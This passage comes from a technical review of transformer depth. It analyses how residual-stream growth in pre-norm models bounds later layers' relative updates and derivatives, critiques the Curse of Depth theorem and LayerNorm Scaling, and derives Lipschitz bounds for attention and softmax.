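Every sublayer in a pre-norm model receives an input of bounded length, which limits the length of its update but not the length of the stream. RMSNorm with gain $\gamma$ produces a vector of length at most $G = \|\gamma\|_\infty\sqrt{d}$, however long the stream is. An attention head averages vectors of the form $W_V x$ and multiplies the average by $W_O$. An average is never longer than the longest vector in it, so the head's output has length at most $\|W_O\|_2\,\|W_V\|_2\,G$. For an MLP that computes $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$, the limit is $\|W_2\|_2\,\|W_1\|_2\,G$, because ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero and so never lengthens a vector.

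Take 4,096 coordinates, gains of 1, and spectral norms of 2 and 3. Then $G = 64$, and the MLP's output has length at most 384. On a stream of length 100 this permits a relative update of 3.84, which excludes very little. On a stream of length 10,000 the relative update is at most 0.04. If $U$ is such a limit for a whole layer, then

$$r_k \le \frac{U}{\|h_k\|}.$$

The assumption about weight norms enters through $U$. To conclude that later layers have smaller relative updates, one needs a single $U$ that covers all of them, gains included. A late layer with larger weights than an early one can make up for the longer stream. (Many recent models use gated MLPs, which multiply two linear maps of the input coordinate by coordinate. Their limit contains $G^2$ instead of $G$, but it doesn't depend on the stream either.)

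### How fast the ratio falls

Bounded updates do not by themselves make the stream grow. If every second layer subtracted what the layer before it had added, the stream would stay short at any depth. The growth depends on the cosine $c$ between update and stream:

$$\|h_{k+1}\|^2 = \|h_k\|^2 + 2c\,\|h_k\|\,\|u_k\| + \|u_k\|^2.$$

Suppose again that all updates have length 1 and the stream starts at zero. Perpendicular updates give a relative update of $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ layers. If all updates point the same way, the stream has length $k$ and the ratio is $1/k$, although the layers then don't turn the stream at all. If each update has a constant positive cosine $c$ with the stream, the ratio also eventually falls at the faster rate. Once the stream is long, each update lengthens it by about $c$, so the ratio approaches $1/(ck)$. An update to a stream of length $L$ adds $2cL + 1$ to its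 squared length, and with $c = 0.1$ the $2cL$ term exceeds 1 within 25 updates.

With a constant negative cosine, however, the stream stops growing when $2c\,\|h\| = -1$. For $c = -0.1$, that happens at length 5, and the relative update stays at 0.2 in deeper layers. This fits what Csordás and colleagues measured in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, where most cosines were negative and the relative update stayed fairly steady.

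The assumption of equal lengths matters as much as the cosine. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, point out that after $L$ independent updates of length 1 the stream has an expected squared length of $L$, so the next layer needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to be able to overwrite it. But if each layer $k$ had an output of length $\sqrt{k}$, the stream would also grow faster. Its squared length would be $1 + 2 + \dots + k \approx k^2/2$, and the relative update would be $\sqrt{2/k}$, only about 1.4 times as large as with equal lengths.

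If updates are perpendicular to the stream, keeping the relative update constant at $r$ requires each update to be $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ times as long as the last. For $r = 0.2$, this is a 4.8-fold increase over 80 layers, which a trained model could well reach. For $r = 1$, the increase is $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. A deep model could therefore make moderate updates at every layer, but its layers could not all overwrite the stream. Franke and colleagues suspect that trained models lengthen their later outputs mainly through the normalisation gains, because regularisation keeps the weight matrices small.

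### Independent Gaussian updates

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ResiDual*, prove a version of the perpendicular case for random updates. Let $g_k$ be the output of sublayer $k$ (attention and MLP count separately), and assume that the $g_k$ are independent, each with Gaussian coordinates of mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The stream entering sublayer $k$ is the sum of the first $k-1$ outputs, so its coordinates have variance $(k-1)\sigma^2$. Xie and colleagues approximate the normalisation by dividing by the corresponding standard deviation:

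$$n_k = \frac{h_k}{\sigma\sqrt{k-1}}.$$

The normalised input then changes from one sublayer to the next by

$$n_{k+1} - n_k = \frac{h_k + g_k}{\sigma\sqrt{k}} - \frac{h_k}{\sigma\sqrt{k-1}} = \frac{\sqrt{k-1}-\sqrt{k}}{\sigma\sqrt{k(k-1)}}\,h_k + \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{k}}\,g_k.$$

Since $h_k$ and $g_k$ are independent, the variances of the two terms add. The first is $(\sqrt{k}-\sqrt{k-1})^2/k$ and the second is $1/k$. Expanding the square gives

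$$\omega_k^2 = \frac{2k - 2\sqrt{k(k-1)}}{k} = \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}\,\bigl(\sqrt{k-1}+\sqrt{k}\bigr)}.$$

The variance of the change in a normalised coordinate is 0.59 at $k = 2$ and 0.03 at $k = 32$, the second sublayer of layer 16. The normalised coordinates have variance 1, so these values are also fractions of a coordinate's typical squared size. The average absolute change falls more slowly, from 0.61 to 0.14, in line with the $1/\sqrt{k}$ rate that Xie and colleagues state as a corollary.

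The variance also equals $2 - 2\sqrt{(k-1)/k}$, which is twice the Block Influence of equal perpendicular updates. The theorem is therefore a random version of the example with thirty-two equal layers, and it has the same limitation. Xie and colleagues conclude that later layers "cannot further refine the representations", but in their own model sublayers 33 to 64 together turn the residual stream by 45 degrees.

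Independence is a reasonable assumption for weights drawn at random before training. But a trained layer computes its update from the stream it reads, so across different inputs the update cannot be independent of the stream unless the update is constant. Kim and Lim found that skipping an earlier layer changed the next layer's update by half its length or more, so trained models are far from satisfying this assumption.

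Xie and colleagues find no decline for post-norm. There the normalisation resets the stream's variance after each sublayer, $n_{k+1} = (n_k + g_k)/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, and the change has variance $2 - 2/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ at every depth, which is 0.59 when $\sigma = 1$. Each reset also shrinks everything written earlier. With $\sigma = 1$, the latest output makes up half of the stream's variance, the one before it a quarter, and so on. In this model, late sublayers therefore have a larger share of the final representation in post-norm, whereas all sublayers have the same share in pre-norm.

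Xie and colleagues built an architecture with both kinds of stream. The sublayers take their input from a post-norm stream, while a plain running sum collects all their outputs and is added at the end. With 18 encoder and 18 decoder layers, the model scored 27.65 on a German–English translation benchmark, compared with 26.57 for pre-norm, and the post-norm model failed to train. The gain is consistent with their account of late layers, but the added path also changes the gradients, so we can't attribute the gain to more varied representations alone.

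### The theorem in *The Curse of Depth*

Sun and colleagues bound the derivatives instead of the change in the stream. Their argument has two stages, of which the first is a lemma about variance. Write $\sigma_k^2$ for the variance of the stream's coordinates at layer $k$. A sublayer's output has a variance that depends on the weights but not on $\sigma_k$, since the normalisation has removed it. Adding the output to the stream adds that variance, plus a term for the correlation between output and stream, which is proportional to $\sigma_k$. For large $\sigma_k$ the correlation term dominates, and so

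$$\sigma_{k+1}^2 = \sigma_k^2\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

up to smaller terms, with a constant $\kappa$ that contains the weights and the correlation. The lemma states that the variance at depth $L$ then lies between a multiple of $L$ and an exponential in $L$.

The second stage multiplies the derivatives of all the layers. Each sublayer contributes the identity plus a term that the normalisation divides by $\sigma$, which leads to

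$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_L}{\partial x_1}\right\|_2 \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_\ell} + \frac{B}{\sigma_\ell^2}\right),$$

where $x_1$ is the first layer's input, $y_L$ the last layer's output, and $A$ and $B$ depend on the weights and dimensions. If the variance grows exponentially, the terms $A/\sigma_\ell$ shrink so quickly that their sum converges, and the product stays below a constant $M$ at any depth. If the variance grows linearly, Sun and colleagues give a bound that grows in proportion to $L$. They prefer linear growth.

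The constant $M$, from which they infer near-identity layers, therefore depends on exponential growth of the variance. The current version of the paper calls the growth sub-exponential in the lemma, while its abstract still says exponential. Sun and colleagues don't solve their recursion, but doing so takes only two lines. Since $\sqrt{1+x} \le 1 + x/2$,

$$\sigma_{k+1} = \sigma_k\sqrt{1+\frac{\kappa}{\sigma_k}} \le \sigma_k + \frac{\kappa}{2}.$$

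The standard deviation rises by at most $\kappa/2$ per layer, and as the stream grows the increase approaches that value. Hence $\sigma_k \approx \kappa k/2$, and the variance grows as $\kappa^2k^2/4$, which is quadratic. One can check this by putting $\sigma_j = \kappa j/2$ back into the lemma's product:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(1 + \frac{2}{j}\right) = \frac{k(k+1)}{2}.$$

The lemma's upper bound is exponential because it keeps the growth factor at its first-layer value, although the factor falls as the stream grows. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\sigma_1 = 1$, the recursion gives a variance of 250 at layer 32, while the upper bound is $2^{31}$, about two billion.

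The result also does not depend on Gaussian weights. If every update has length at most $U$, the stream has length at most $\|h_0\| + kU$ after $k$ updates, and its variance is at most quadratic in $k$. Exponential growth requires updates that grow exponentially. If $\sigma_\ell^2 = e^\ell$, as in the case that yields $M$, the stream becomes 1.65 times as long at each layer. By the triangle inequality, each relative update is then at least 0.65, so every layer changes the stream substantially.

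Larger weights could produce such updates, but then $A$ would grow along with $\sigma_\ell$, and the bound would no longer converge. (Biases are a loophole. They lengthen an update without adding to its derivative, so a model could have exponentially growing biases and a constant end-to-end bound.)

Holding $A$ and $B$ fixed, the product behaves as follows for large $L$:

| Growth of the variance | Where it comes from | End-to-end bound |
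|---|---|---|
| Linear, $\sigma_\ell^2 = \ell$ | updates uncorrelated with the stream | roughly $e^{2A\sqrt{L}}$ |
| Quadratic, $\sigma_\ell^2 = \kappa^2\ell^2/4$ | a constant positive correlation | a multiple of $L^{2A/\kappa}$ |
| Exponential, $\sigma_\ell^2 = e^\ell$ | exponentially growing updates | constant |

The first row differs from the published result. In the proof for linear growth, Sun and colleagues write $A/k$ where $\sigma_k = \sqrt{k}$ gives $A/\sqrt{k}$. Their assumptions also support this row, because zero-mean weights that are independent of the stream produce outputs uncorrelated with it. The correlation term and quadratic growth appear only if that independence fails.

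The argument about single layers still holds. The part of a layer's derivative that differs from the identity has a bound of order $A/\sigma_\ell$, which falls as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ if the variance grows linearly with depth and as $1/\ell$ if it grows quadratically. This supports a gradual decline in sensitivity under fixed weights. With quadratic growth, the bound at layer 32 is half the bound at layer 16, and the layers don't suddenly become identity maps at any depth.

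### The experiments behind the theorem

Sun and colleagues removed one layer at a time from pre-norm models of the Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek families, without further training, and measured the effect on a multiple-choice exam (MMLU). Many removals beyond about the 18th layer lowered accuracy only slightly, and a few raised it. By contrast, removing late layers did the most harm in BERT-Large, a post-norm model tested on question answering.

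BERT-Large differs from the other models in far more than its normalisation, so Sun and colleagues also trained two 130-million-parameter models that differ only in where they normalise. The reversal appeared again. In the post-norm model the early layers were similar to one another and could be removed with little harm, while in the pre-norm model this was true of most layers after the first. This is the paper's best evidence that normalisation affects which layers are dispensable, and the halving of earlier outputs in Xie and colleagues' post-norm model suggests a reason.

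The size of the effect is harder to judge because such a small model has little accuracy to lose. The benchmark was ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, mostly with four options, so guessing scores about 25%. In *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026), a pre-norm model of similar size scored only 35%, after far more training than Sun and colleagues gave theirs.

The similarity measurements are weaker evidence. In Qwen3-8B, nearly half of the layers had an angular distance below 0.2 from the preceding layer. That threshold corresponds to 36 degrees, and if every layer added an update of the same size, perpendicular to all earlier ones, the third layer would already fall below it. Sun and colleagues also plot the Jacobians of LLaMA2-7B, averaged over tokens, and their off-diagonal entries shrink with depth. But averaging can cancel entries of opposite sign. If an entry is $+5$ for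 half of the tokens and $-5$ for the other half, its average is zero, even though the layer is sensitive on every token.

The pattern also failed to appear in the image layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text. Those layers were about equally important at every depth, while the language layers became easier to remove with depth. The theorem does not distinguish words from images, and Sun and colleagues do not explain the difference.

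### LayerNorm Scaling

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the output of the normalisation at layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Deeper sublayers receive smaller inputs and produce smaller updates, so the residual stream grows more slowly. In trained models of 130 million parameters, the variance at the last layer fell from as much as 175 to about 25.

It also improved training. Perplexity fell from 26.73 to 25.76 at 130 million parameters and from 17.02 to 15.71 at 1 billion. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. Removing late layers from the small model did more damage than before, which would be expected if those layers now contributed more.

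The theory doesn't explain this improvement. With the scaling, the recursion becomes

$$\sigma_{k+1}^2 = \sigma_k^2\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{k}\,\sigma_k}\right),$$

and the same steps as before give $\sigma_k \approx \kappa\sqrt{k}$, so the variance does grow linearly, as intended. But the factor $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ also enters each layer's derivative. The part that differs from the identity now has a bound of $A/(\sqrt{\ell}\,\sigma_\ell) \approx A/(\kappa\ell)$, compared with $2A/(\kappa\ell)$ without the scaling. By this measure the scaled layers are closer to the identity than the unscaled ones. (The published proof makes the scaled bound smaller still, because $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ turns into $1/\ell$ between two lines without a reason.)

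Perpendicular updates lead to the same conclusion. If update $k$ has length $1/\sqrt{k}$, the squared length of the stream is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows only logarithmically. The 32nd relative update is then 0.09, compared with 0.18 for equal updates, because the update has shrunk by a larger factor than the stream.

These calculations hold the weights fixed, but training can change them. Srivastava and Kanan report that the gains a model learns under LayerNorm Scaling largely undo the fixed factors. The benefit may therefore come from how the factors affect training, especially early on, rather than from a lasting change in the ratio of update to stream. Results from changing the factor's placement also suggest this. Moving it from the sublayer's input to its output raised perplexity from 25.76 to 26.53 in the 130-million-parameter language model. In an image classifier, scaling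 the output worked better, and scaling the input lowered accuracy.

### Bounds for trained models

The theorems so far describe random weights. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what an optimally trained model can look like. It treats training as an optimal control problem, in which depth is time and each update is a velocity that steers the representation towards a low loss at the end. For pre-norm, the training loss does not penalize large velocities. The optimality condition requires maximizing a linear function over all possible velocities, and such a function has no maximum. Kan and colleagues conclude that the problem is ill-posed and admits solutions with arbitrarily large updates, though it doesn't follow that training finds them.

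Weight decay makes the problem well-posed by penalising large weights. Kan and colleagues then bound the average absolute value of the final stream by a multiple of $(1+C)^D$ for $D$ layers, where $C$ depends on the strength of the decay. They warn that the stream can still grow exponentially, but an upper bound can't show that. If weight decay keeps weights and gains below a common limit, the updates are bounded and the stream's length grows at most linearly with depth. Their bound is also proportional to the size of the input, but a pre-norm model's updates are not, so $C$ must depend on more than the decay.

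Kan and colleagues' strongest result is for peri-norm, which normalises both the input and the output of every sublayer. The output normalisation confines each update to an ellipsoid of fixed size, so there is a largest possible update. Adding up these largest updates across layers shows that the average absolute value of the residual stream grows at most linearly with depth and its variance at most quadratically. They do not analyse post-norm.

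Proving that a late layer's update is small relative to the stream requires a lower bound on the stream's length, but Kan and colleagues give upper bounds. For peri-norm, their setting even implies a limit on how quickly relative updates can shrink. Suppose all output gains are 1, the output biases are 0, and the starting stream has length $\sqrt{d}$. Every update then has length $\sqrt{d}$, and the stream entering sublayer $k$ has length at most $k\sqrt{d}$, so the relative update is at least $1/k$. An ordinary pre-norm model has no such minimum, because its sublayers can output zero.

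(Kan and colleagues list OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 among the models that use peri-norm. The two models that Gahtan and colleagues measured from these families lay on opposite sides of the reference for equal updates, so the placement of the normalisation alone evidently doesn't decide how similar a model's layers are.)

### Tokens that attention no longer moves

Late layers might also change the representation little because attention has already gathered the tokens into clusters and now barely moves them. Geshkovski and co-authors study this clustering in idealised models, where each token is a point on a sphere and attention draws the points together. Under some conditions the tokens form clusters that persist over many layers before merging, a state known as metastability.

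A case with two clusters shows how this can happen. Half of the tokens sit at a unit vector $p$ and the other half at a perpendicular unit vector $q$. A token at $x$ attends to a token at $y$ with a weight proportional to $e^{\beta\,x\cdot y}$, and moves along the sphere towards the weighted average. A token at $p$ gives all the tokens at $q$ a combined weight of

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta}},$$

and this is also its speed towards $q$, if one unit of time stands for one layer. At $\beta = 1$, $w$ is 0.27, and the clusters initially approach each other by about 31 degrees per layer. At $\beta = 9$, $w$ is 0.00012, and 80 layers bring them only about one degree closer.

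Pre-norm slows the approach further. Attention outputs a vector very close to $p$, which points along the stream, so each layer lengthens the stream by about 1, and layer $k$ turns it by only about $w/k$. Over 80 layers the turns add up to about $5w$ instead of $80w$. This is the aligned case from before, with a relative update of order $1/k$.

The example leaves out the MLPs, the separate weights of each layer and head, the token positions, and the rule that a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. An MLP could move both clusters while keeping each one intact. Persistent clusters are therefore a reason to expect small changes from attention, but they do not limit the update of a whole layer.

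### Whether stream growth makes late layers weak

Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that if growth of the stream weakens late layers, preventing that growth should make them useful. A late layer could compensate by writing longer updates, but weight decay penalises the large weights this would take. Input normalisation also removes the length of each token's stream from the sublayer's input, so a layer can match the length of its updates to the stream only on average over tokens.

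Their architecture keeps the direction of the residual stream separate from its length. It removes the part of each update that points along the stream and scales the rest relative to the stream's length, so depth no longer reduces how far a layer can turn the stream. The resulting models outperformed ordinary transformers, and the margin grew with depth. An earlier attempt, which only multiplied each update by the stream's length, was unstable because updates aligned with the stream compounded from layer to layer and made it grow exponentially.

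The cause of the improvement is unclear, because the architecture also removes the aligned part of every update and adds a factor that varies the update's size from token to token. A better test would change how much a model uses its late layers without changing the architecture.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a test. It trains pre-norm models that start shallow and grow during training by repeatedly copying a group of middle layers. The finished model has the same architecture as one trained at full depth from the start. At 1.7 billion parameters, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy on a synthetic reasoning task by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more. On mathematical word problems, the grown models scored 16.1 and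 18.6, depending on how layers were copied, and the ordinary model scored 13.8.

This shows that pre-norm does not force late layers to be idle. All of these models had an additive stream, and the order in which their layers were added changed what the late layers did. Growth of the stream could still be harmful, because adding layers to a model may also change the lengths of its updates.

Kapl and colleagues also tested LayerNorm Scaling and found the opposite of what Sun and colleagues had reported. At both sizes they trained, the model with LayerNorm Scaling did less of its computation in late layers than the ordinary model and reached its peak accuracy earlier. At 1.7 billion parameters, the two models had about the same loss. The model with LayerNorm Scaling did worse on word problems (11.0) but better on the synthetic reasoning tasks (44.4 against 34.8).

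Differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Sun and colleagues removed layers from a model with 130 million parameters, while Kapl and colleagues read off predictions at intermediate layers of models trained on 200 to 400 billion tokens. Sun and colleagues also warn that LayerNorm Scaling loses much of its benefit when combined with an initialisation that already shrinks the output weights, so any replication should state which initialisation it used. Until someone applies the same tests to the same models, the claim that LayerNorm Scaling makes late layers more useful rests mainly on results from a small model.

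Srivastava and Kanan reject the idea that growth is a defect. They examined 16 trained language models from nine families and found that the normalisation gains, especially those before the MLPs, become larger and change direction steadily with depth. They interpret this as a code for a layer's position. Their method, LayerRoPE, makes the code explicit. All layers share one gain vector, which each layer scales by a learned power of its depth and rotates by an angle that also depends on depth. LayerRoPE does this for both the input and the output of each sublayer.

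At 1.3 billion parameters, the final variance of the residual stream was four times as high in the LayerRoPE model as in the pre-norm model, and 14 times as high as with LayerNorm Scaling. Srivastava and Kanan estimate that the LayerRoPE model reached the pre-norm model's loss with 3.4 times less training compute. In narrow models of 48 to 512 layers, LayerRoPE's loss fell almost steadily as they added layers, whereas pre-norm stopped improving after 256 layers and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. Very deep models can evidently train well even when the stream's variance is high.

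The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a stream can grow in two ways that have opposite implications for late layers. From the formula for the stream's length,

$$\frac{\|h_{k+1}\|^2}{\|h_k\|^2} = 1 + 2rc + r^2.$$

If the updates keep a fixed length, the stream grows while $r$ falls, and this is the growth Figliolia and Millidge blame. If the updates lengthen with depth, the stream grows even faster, but $r$ can stay constant. LayerRoPE is closer to the second case, since its learned schedule scales down the inputs to deeper sublayers and scales up their outputs.

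The variance of the residual stream doesn't show whether a late layer is weak. If the variance quadruples, the stream's norm doubles, and if the updates also double in norm, each layer rotates the stream by the same angle as before. Comparing the competing designs would require the relative update size and the cosine between the stream before and after each layer, as well as the loss.

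## Bounding a layer's sensitivity from its weights and input scale

A layer that writes a short update can still respond sharply to small changes in the stream, so claim 2 needs a bound on the derivative of the update. For the attention sublayer of a pre-norm layer, the chain rule gives

$$J_a(h) = J_{\mathrm{Attn}}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))\; J_{\mathrm{Norm}}(h),$$

where $h$ now stands for the streams of all tokens, since attention mixes them. The MLP sublayer has a derivative of the same form. A bound therefore needs one factor for the sublayer and one for the normalisation before it. For a simple MLP, the first factor follows from the spectral norms of the weights. For attention, it also depends on the size of the inputs.

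### Why attention needs a limit on token size

An attention head computes three vectors from each token $x$: a query $W_Q x$, a key $W_K x$ and a value $W_V x$. The score that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the number of coordinates per head. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, each proportional to the exponential of its score. The head outputs the weighted average of the values.

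Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. One can see why with tokens that are single numbers and weights that all equal 1. Let the tokens be $x$, $s$ and $-s$. The output for the first token is

$$f(x) = \frac{x\,e^{x^2} + s\,e^{sx} - s\,e^{-sx}}{e^{x^2} + e^{sx} + e^{-sx}}.$$

At $x = 0$ all three attention weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. The derivative there is $(1 + 2s^2)/3$, which is 1 for $s = 1$, 67 for $s = 10$ and 6,667 for $s = 100$. With $s = 100$, raising $x$ from 0 to 0.01 moves the output from 0 to 57.5.

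When $x$ becomes positive, the first token's attention shifts to the token at $s$. The output changes by about $s$ while $x$ changes by a few multiples of $1/s$, so the slope grows as $s^2$. In the general proof, Kim and colleagues show that the derivative at a zero token contains the variance of all the tokens, which has no upper limit. The result also holds for vectors, for several heads, and when the queries and keys have biases.

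They propose a different kind of attention that has a finite constant. It scores tokens by the distance between query and key instead of their dot product, and it uses the same matrix for queries and keys. A bound for this variant doesn't apply to an ordinary language model. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) note in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that all existing upper bounds for dot-product attention restrict the inputs to a bounded set. They consider this a mild restriction because a model has only finitely many possible inputs. The restriction guarantees a finite constant, but not a small one, as the example with $s = 100$ shows.

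In a pre-norm model, normalization limits the size of each sublayer's input. The output of RMSNorm has norm at most $\|\gamma\|_\infty\sqrt{d}$, and LayerNorm's bias can add up to $\|\beta\|_\infty\sqrt{d}$. This bound is large in a wide model, and attention's sensitivity can grow with its square.

### Growth with the length of the text

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, bound the sensitivity of a single head for texts of $n$ tokens, each of length at most $R$. They measure a change by the square root of its summed squares over all tokens and coordinates. With $A = W_K^\top W_Q/\sqrt{d_h}$, the Lipschitz constant is at most

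$$\sqrt{3}\,\|W_V\|_2\,\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2\,R^4\,(4n+1) + n}.$$

For masked attention, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the bound has $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$. (Meyer and colleagues restate the masked bound with $4n+1$, which is still true but about twice as large.) The bound grows as $R^2$ for large tokens, like the slope in the three-token example, and it grows as $\sqrt{n}$ with the length of the text.

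The $\sqrt{n}$ comes from tokens that many others attend to. Suppose all $n$ tokens attend only to token 1, and $W_V$ is the identity. Moving token 1 by a distance $\delta$ then moves each of the $n$ outputs by $\delta$, a total change of $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$ in Euclidean norm. Castin and colleagues show that growth of this order is possible at realistic token sizes. For $W_V = I$, they prove a lower bound of $\sqrt{n-1}/2$ as long as $n \le 1 + e^{2R^2\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ here depends on the eigenvalues of $A$. They estimate $R^2\gamma$ at 100 to 1,000 for trained BERT and GPT-2, so the condition holds for any text one could process. These bounds describe the worst input. If all tokens are identical, the local constant is 1 however long the text is.

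There is also a bound that doesn't depend on $n$, which Castin and colleagues take from work that treats a very long text as a probability distribution over tokens:

$$\|W_V\|_2\,(1 + 3\|A\|_2R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|_2R^2}.$$

If $\|A\|_2R^2$ is 100, the exponential alone has 87 digits. At that scale the $\sqrt{n}$ bound is far smaller for every practical text.

Unless the highest scores are exactly tied, scaling up all the tokens of a fixed text together eventually makes each token put all its attention on a single token, which may be itself. The attention weights then stop responding to small changes, and the local Lipschitz constant is at most about $\|W_V\|_2\sqrt{n}$, with no factor of $R$. Inputs with exact ties form a set of volume zero, but they matter because the derivative is also large in thin regions around them. In the example with $s = 100$, the slope is 6,667 for the token at $x = 0$,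 which gives all three tokens equal scores, and 0.46 at $x = 0.1$.

Castin and colleagues measured how sensitive attention is on ordinary text. They fed passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles to BERT and GPT-2, two 12-layer models, and computed the local Lipschitz constant of the attention sublayer at each passage. In trained BERT, and in GPT-2 with random weights, the constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2.7 from 2 to 100 tokens, compared with 7.1 for $\sqrt{n}$.

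Castin and colleagues also constructed inputs in which all tokens but one are identical and all lie on the same line. The constant grew as $\sqrt{n}$ on these inputs. For BERT, the constructed tokens were about as long as real ones. For the random GPT-2, they had to be nearly four times as long as real ones (100 instead of 27.7), and shorter ones gave slower growth.

In trained GPT-2, by contrast, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt{n}$ even on real text. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed $R$. Castin and colleagues attribute the faster growth to a correlation between the length of a passage and the size of its tokens after LayerNorm. Token sizes can still vary after LayerNorm because unequal gains place its outputs on an ellipsoid. A growth rate measured on passages of up to 100 tokens is weak evidence about a model that reads 100,000.

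### Measuring by the most affected token

The factor $\sqrt{n}$ depends on how one adds up changes over tokens. Emadi measures a set of token vectors by its largest member,

$$\|X\|_{\infty,\mathrm{rms}} = \max_i \frac{\|x_i\|_2}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where the division by $\sqrt{d}$ gives a vector whose coordinates are all $\pm 1$ a size of 1. If every token attends to token 1 and token 1 moves by $\delta$, every output moves by $\delta$, and in this norm the ratio is 1 instead of $\sqrt{n}$. Because an average is never longer than its longest member, mixing tokens cannot increase the norm.

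Both norms are legitimate, but converting a bound from one to the other can loosen it by a factor of up to $\sqrt{n}$. The worst-token norm suits claims about the prediction at one position. For claims about the total change over a text, one can either use the other norm or convert a worst-token bound and accept the looser result.

#### The softmax factor

Emadi's main theorem gives the exact sensitivity of softmax. Let $p$ be the attention weights of one token, and let the model divide all scores by a temperature $\tau$, normally 1. Choose a set $S$ of tokens with total weight $p(S)$, raise their scores by a small amount $\delta$ and lower all other scores by $\delta$. The tokens in $S$ then gain a total weight of $2p(S)(1-p(S))\,\delta/\tau$, and the others lose the same amount. The absolute changes add up to $4p(S)(1-p(S))\,\delta/\tau$. No other change of scores by at most $\delta$ shifts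 more weight, so the sensitivity is

$$\frac{\theta(p)}{\tau}, \qquad \theta(p) = 4\max_S\, p(S)\,(1-p(S)).$$

The factor $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when the attention weights can be split into two groups with equal totals. The weights $(0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1)$ are uneven, but the first two add up to 0.5, so $\theta = 1$. This means $\theta$ doesn't measure how concentrated attention is. It is small only when one token has most of the weight. A top weight of 0.9 gives $\theta = 0.36$, and one of 0.99 gives 0.04. In general, $\theta$ is at least $1 - p_{\max}^2$, where $p_{\max}$ is the top weight, so $\theta$ is still above 0.9 when the top weight is 0.3.

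Emadi tested whether training makes attention less sensitive by concentrating it, using the three pre-norm training runs of 774-million-parameter models. Attention did become more concentrated. Over the 2,000 training steps, the average top weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, and normalised entropy, which is 1 for evenly spread attention, fell from 0.987 to 0.726. But the median of $\theta$ stayed at 0.995 or higher in each of the three layers measured (the first, the middle and the last). These values are lower bounds, because finding $\theta$ exactly for a long text is computationally hard. They come from a simple procedure that adds up the largest weights until their total is close to one half. Since $\theta$ cannot exceed 1, the true medians must lie between 0.995 and 1.

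A minority of tokens did become less sensitive. In the middle layer, the lowest 5% of $\theta$ values were at or below a cutoff that ranged from 0.26 to 0.58 across runs, and the corresponding top weights approached 0.9. But the bound for a head uses the largest $\theta$ of any token, so these tokens don't lower it. The two post-norm runs that stalled also had values near 1, because their attention had remained almost uniform, so a high $\theta$ evidently doesn't show whether a model has learned anything. These runs covered only 131 million tokens of text, which leaves open whether fully trained models have more dominant tokens.

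#### Two pathways through attention

A change in the tokens affects a head's output in two ways. It changes the values that the head averages, and it changes the weights of the average. Emadi bounds the two effects separately. If no input exceeds $B$ in the worst-token norm, the derivative of an attention sublayer with $H$ heads is at most

$$\|W_O\|_2 \sum_{h=1}^{H} \|W_V^h\|_2 \left(1 + \frac{\theta_h}{\tau}\cdot\frac{2dB^2}{\sqrt{d_h}}\,\|W_Q^h\|_2\,\|W_K^h\|_2\right),$$

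where $\theta_h$ is the largest $\theta$ of any token in head $h$.

The 1 in the brackets accounts for the change through the values, and the other term for the change through the attention scores. Moving every token by at most $\delta$ changes each query by at most $\|W_Q^h\|_2\,\delta$ and each key by at most $\|W_K^h\|_2\,\delta$. Since the tokens have length at most $B\sqrt{d}$, each score changes by at most $2B\sqrt{d}\,\|W_Q^h\|_2\|W_K^h\|_2\,\delta/\sqrt{d_h}$. Softmax turns this into a shift of attention weight, which contributes the factor $\theta_h/\tau$. The shifted weight multiplies values of length up to $\|W_V^h\|_2 B\sqrt{d}$, which gives the second factor of $B\sqrt{d}$.

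This bound applies at one input, where $\theta_h$ is known. Comparing two inputs some distance apart requires setting $\theta_h = 1$, because the attention weights along the path between them could take any values. This gives a Lipschitz constant for all inputs of size at most $B$. Emadi assumes projections without biases and leaves grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, for future work. However, the proof treats each head separately, so shared matrices should not invalidate it.

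### From the normalised input to the stream

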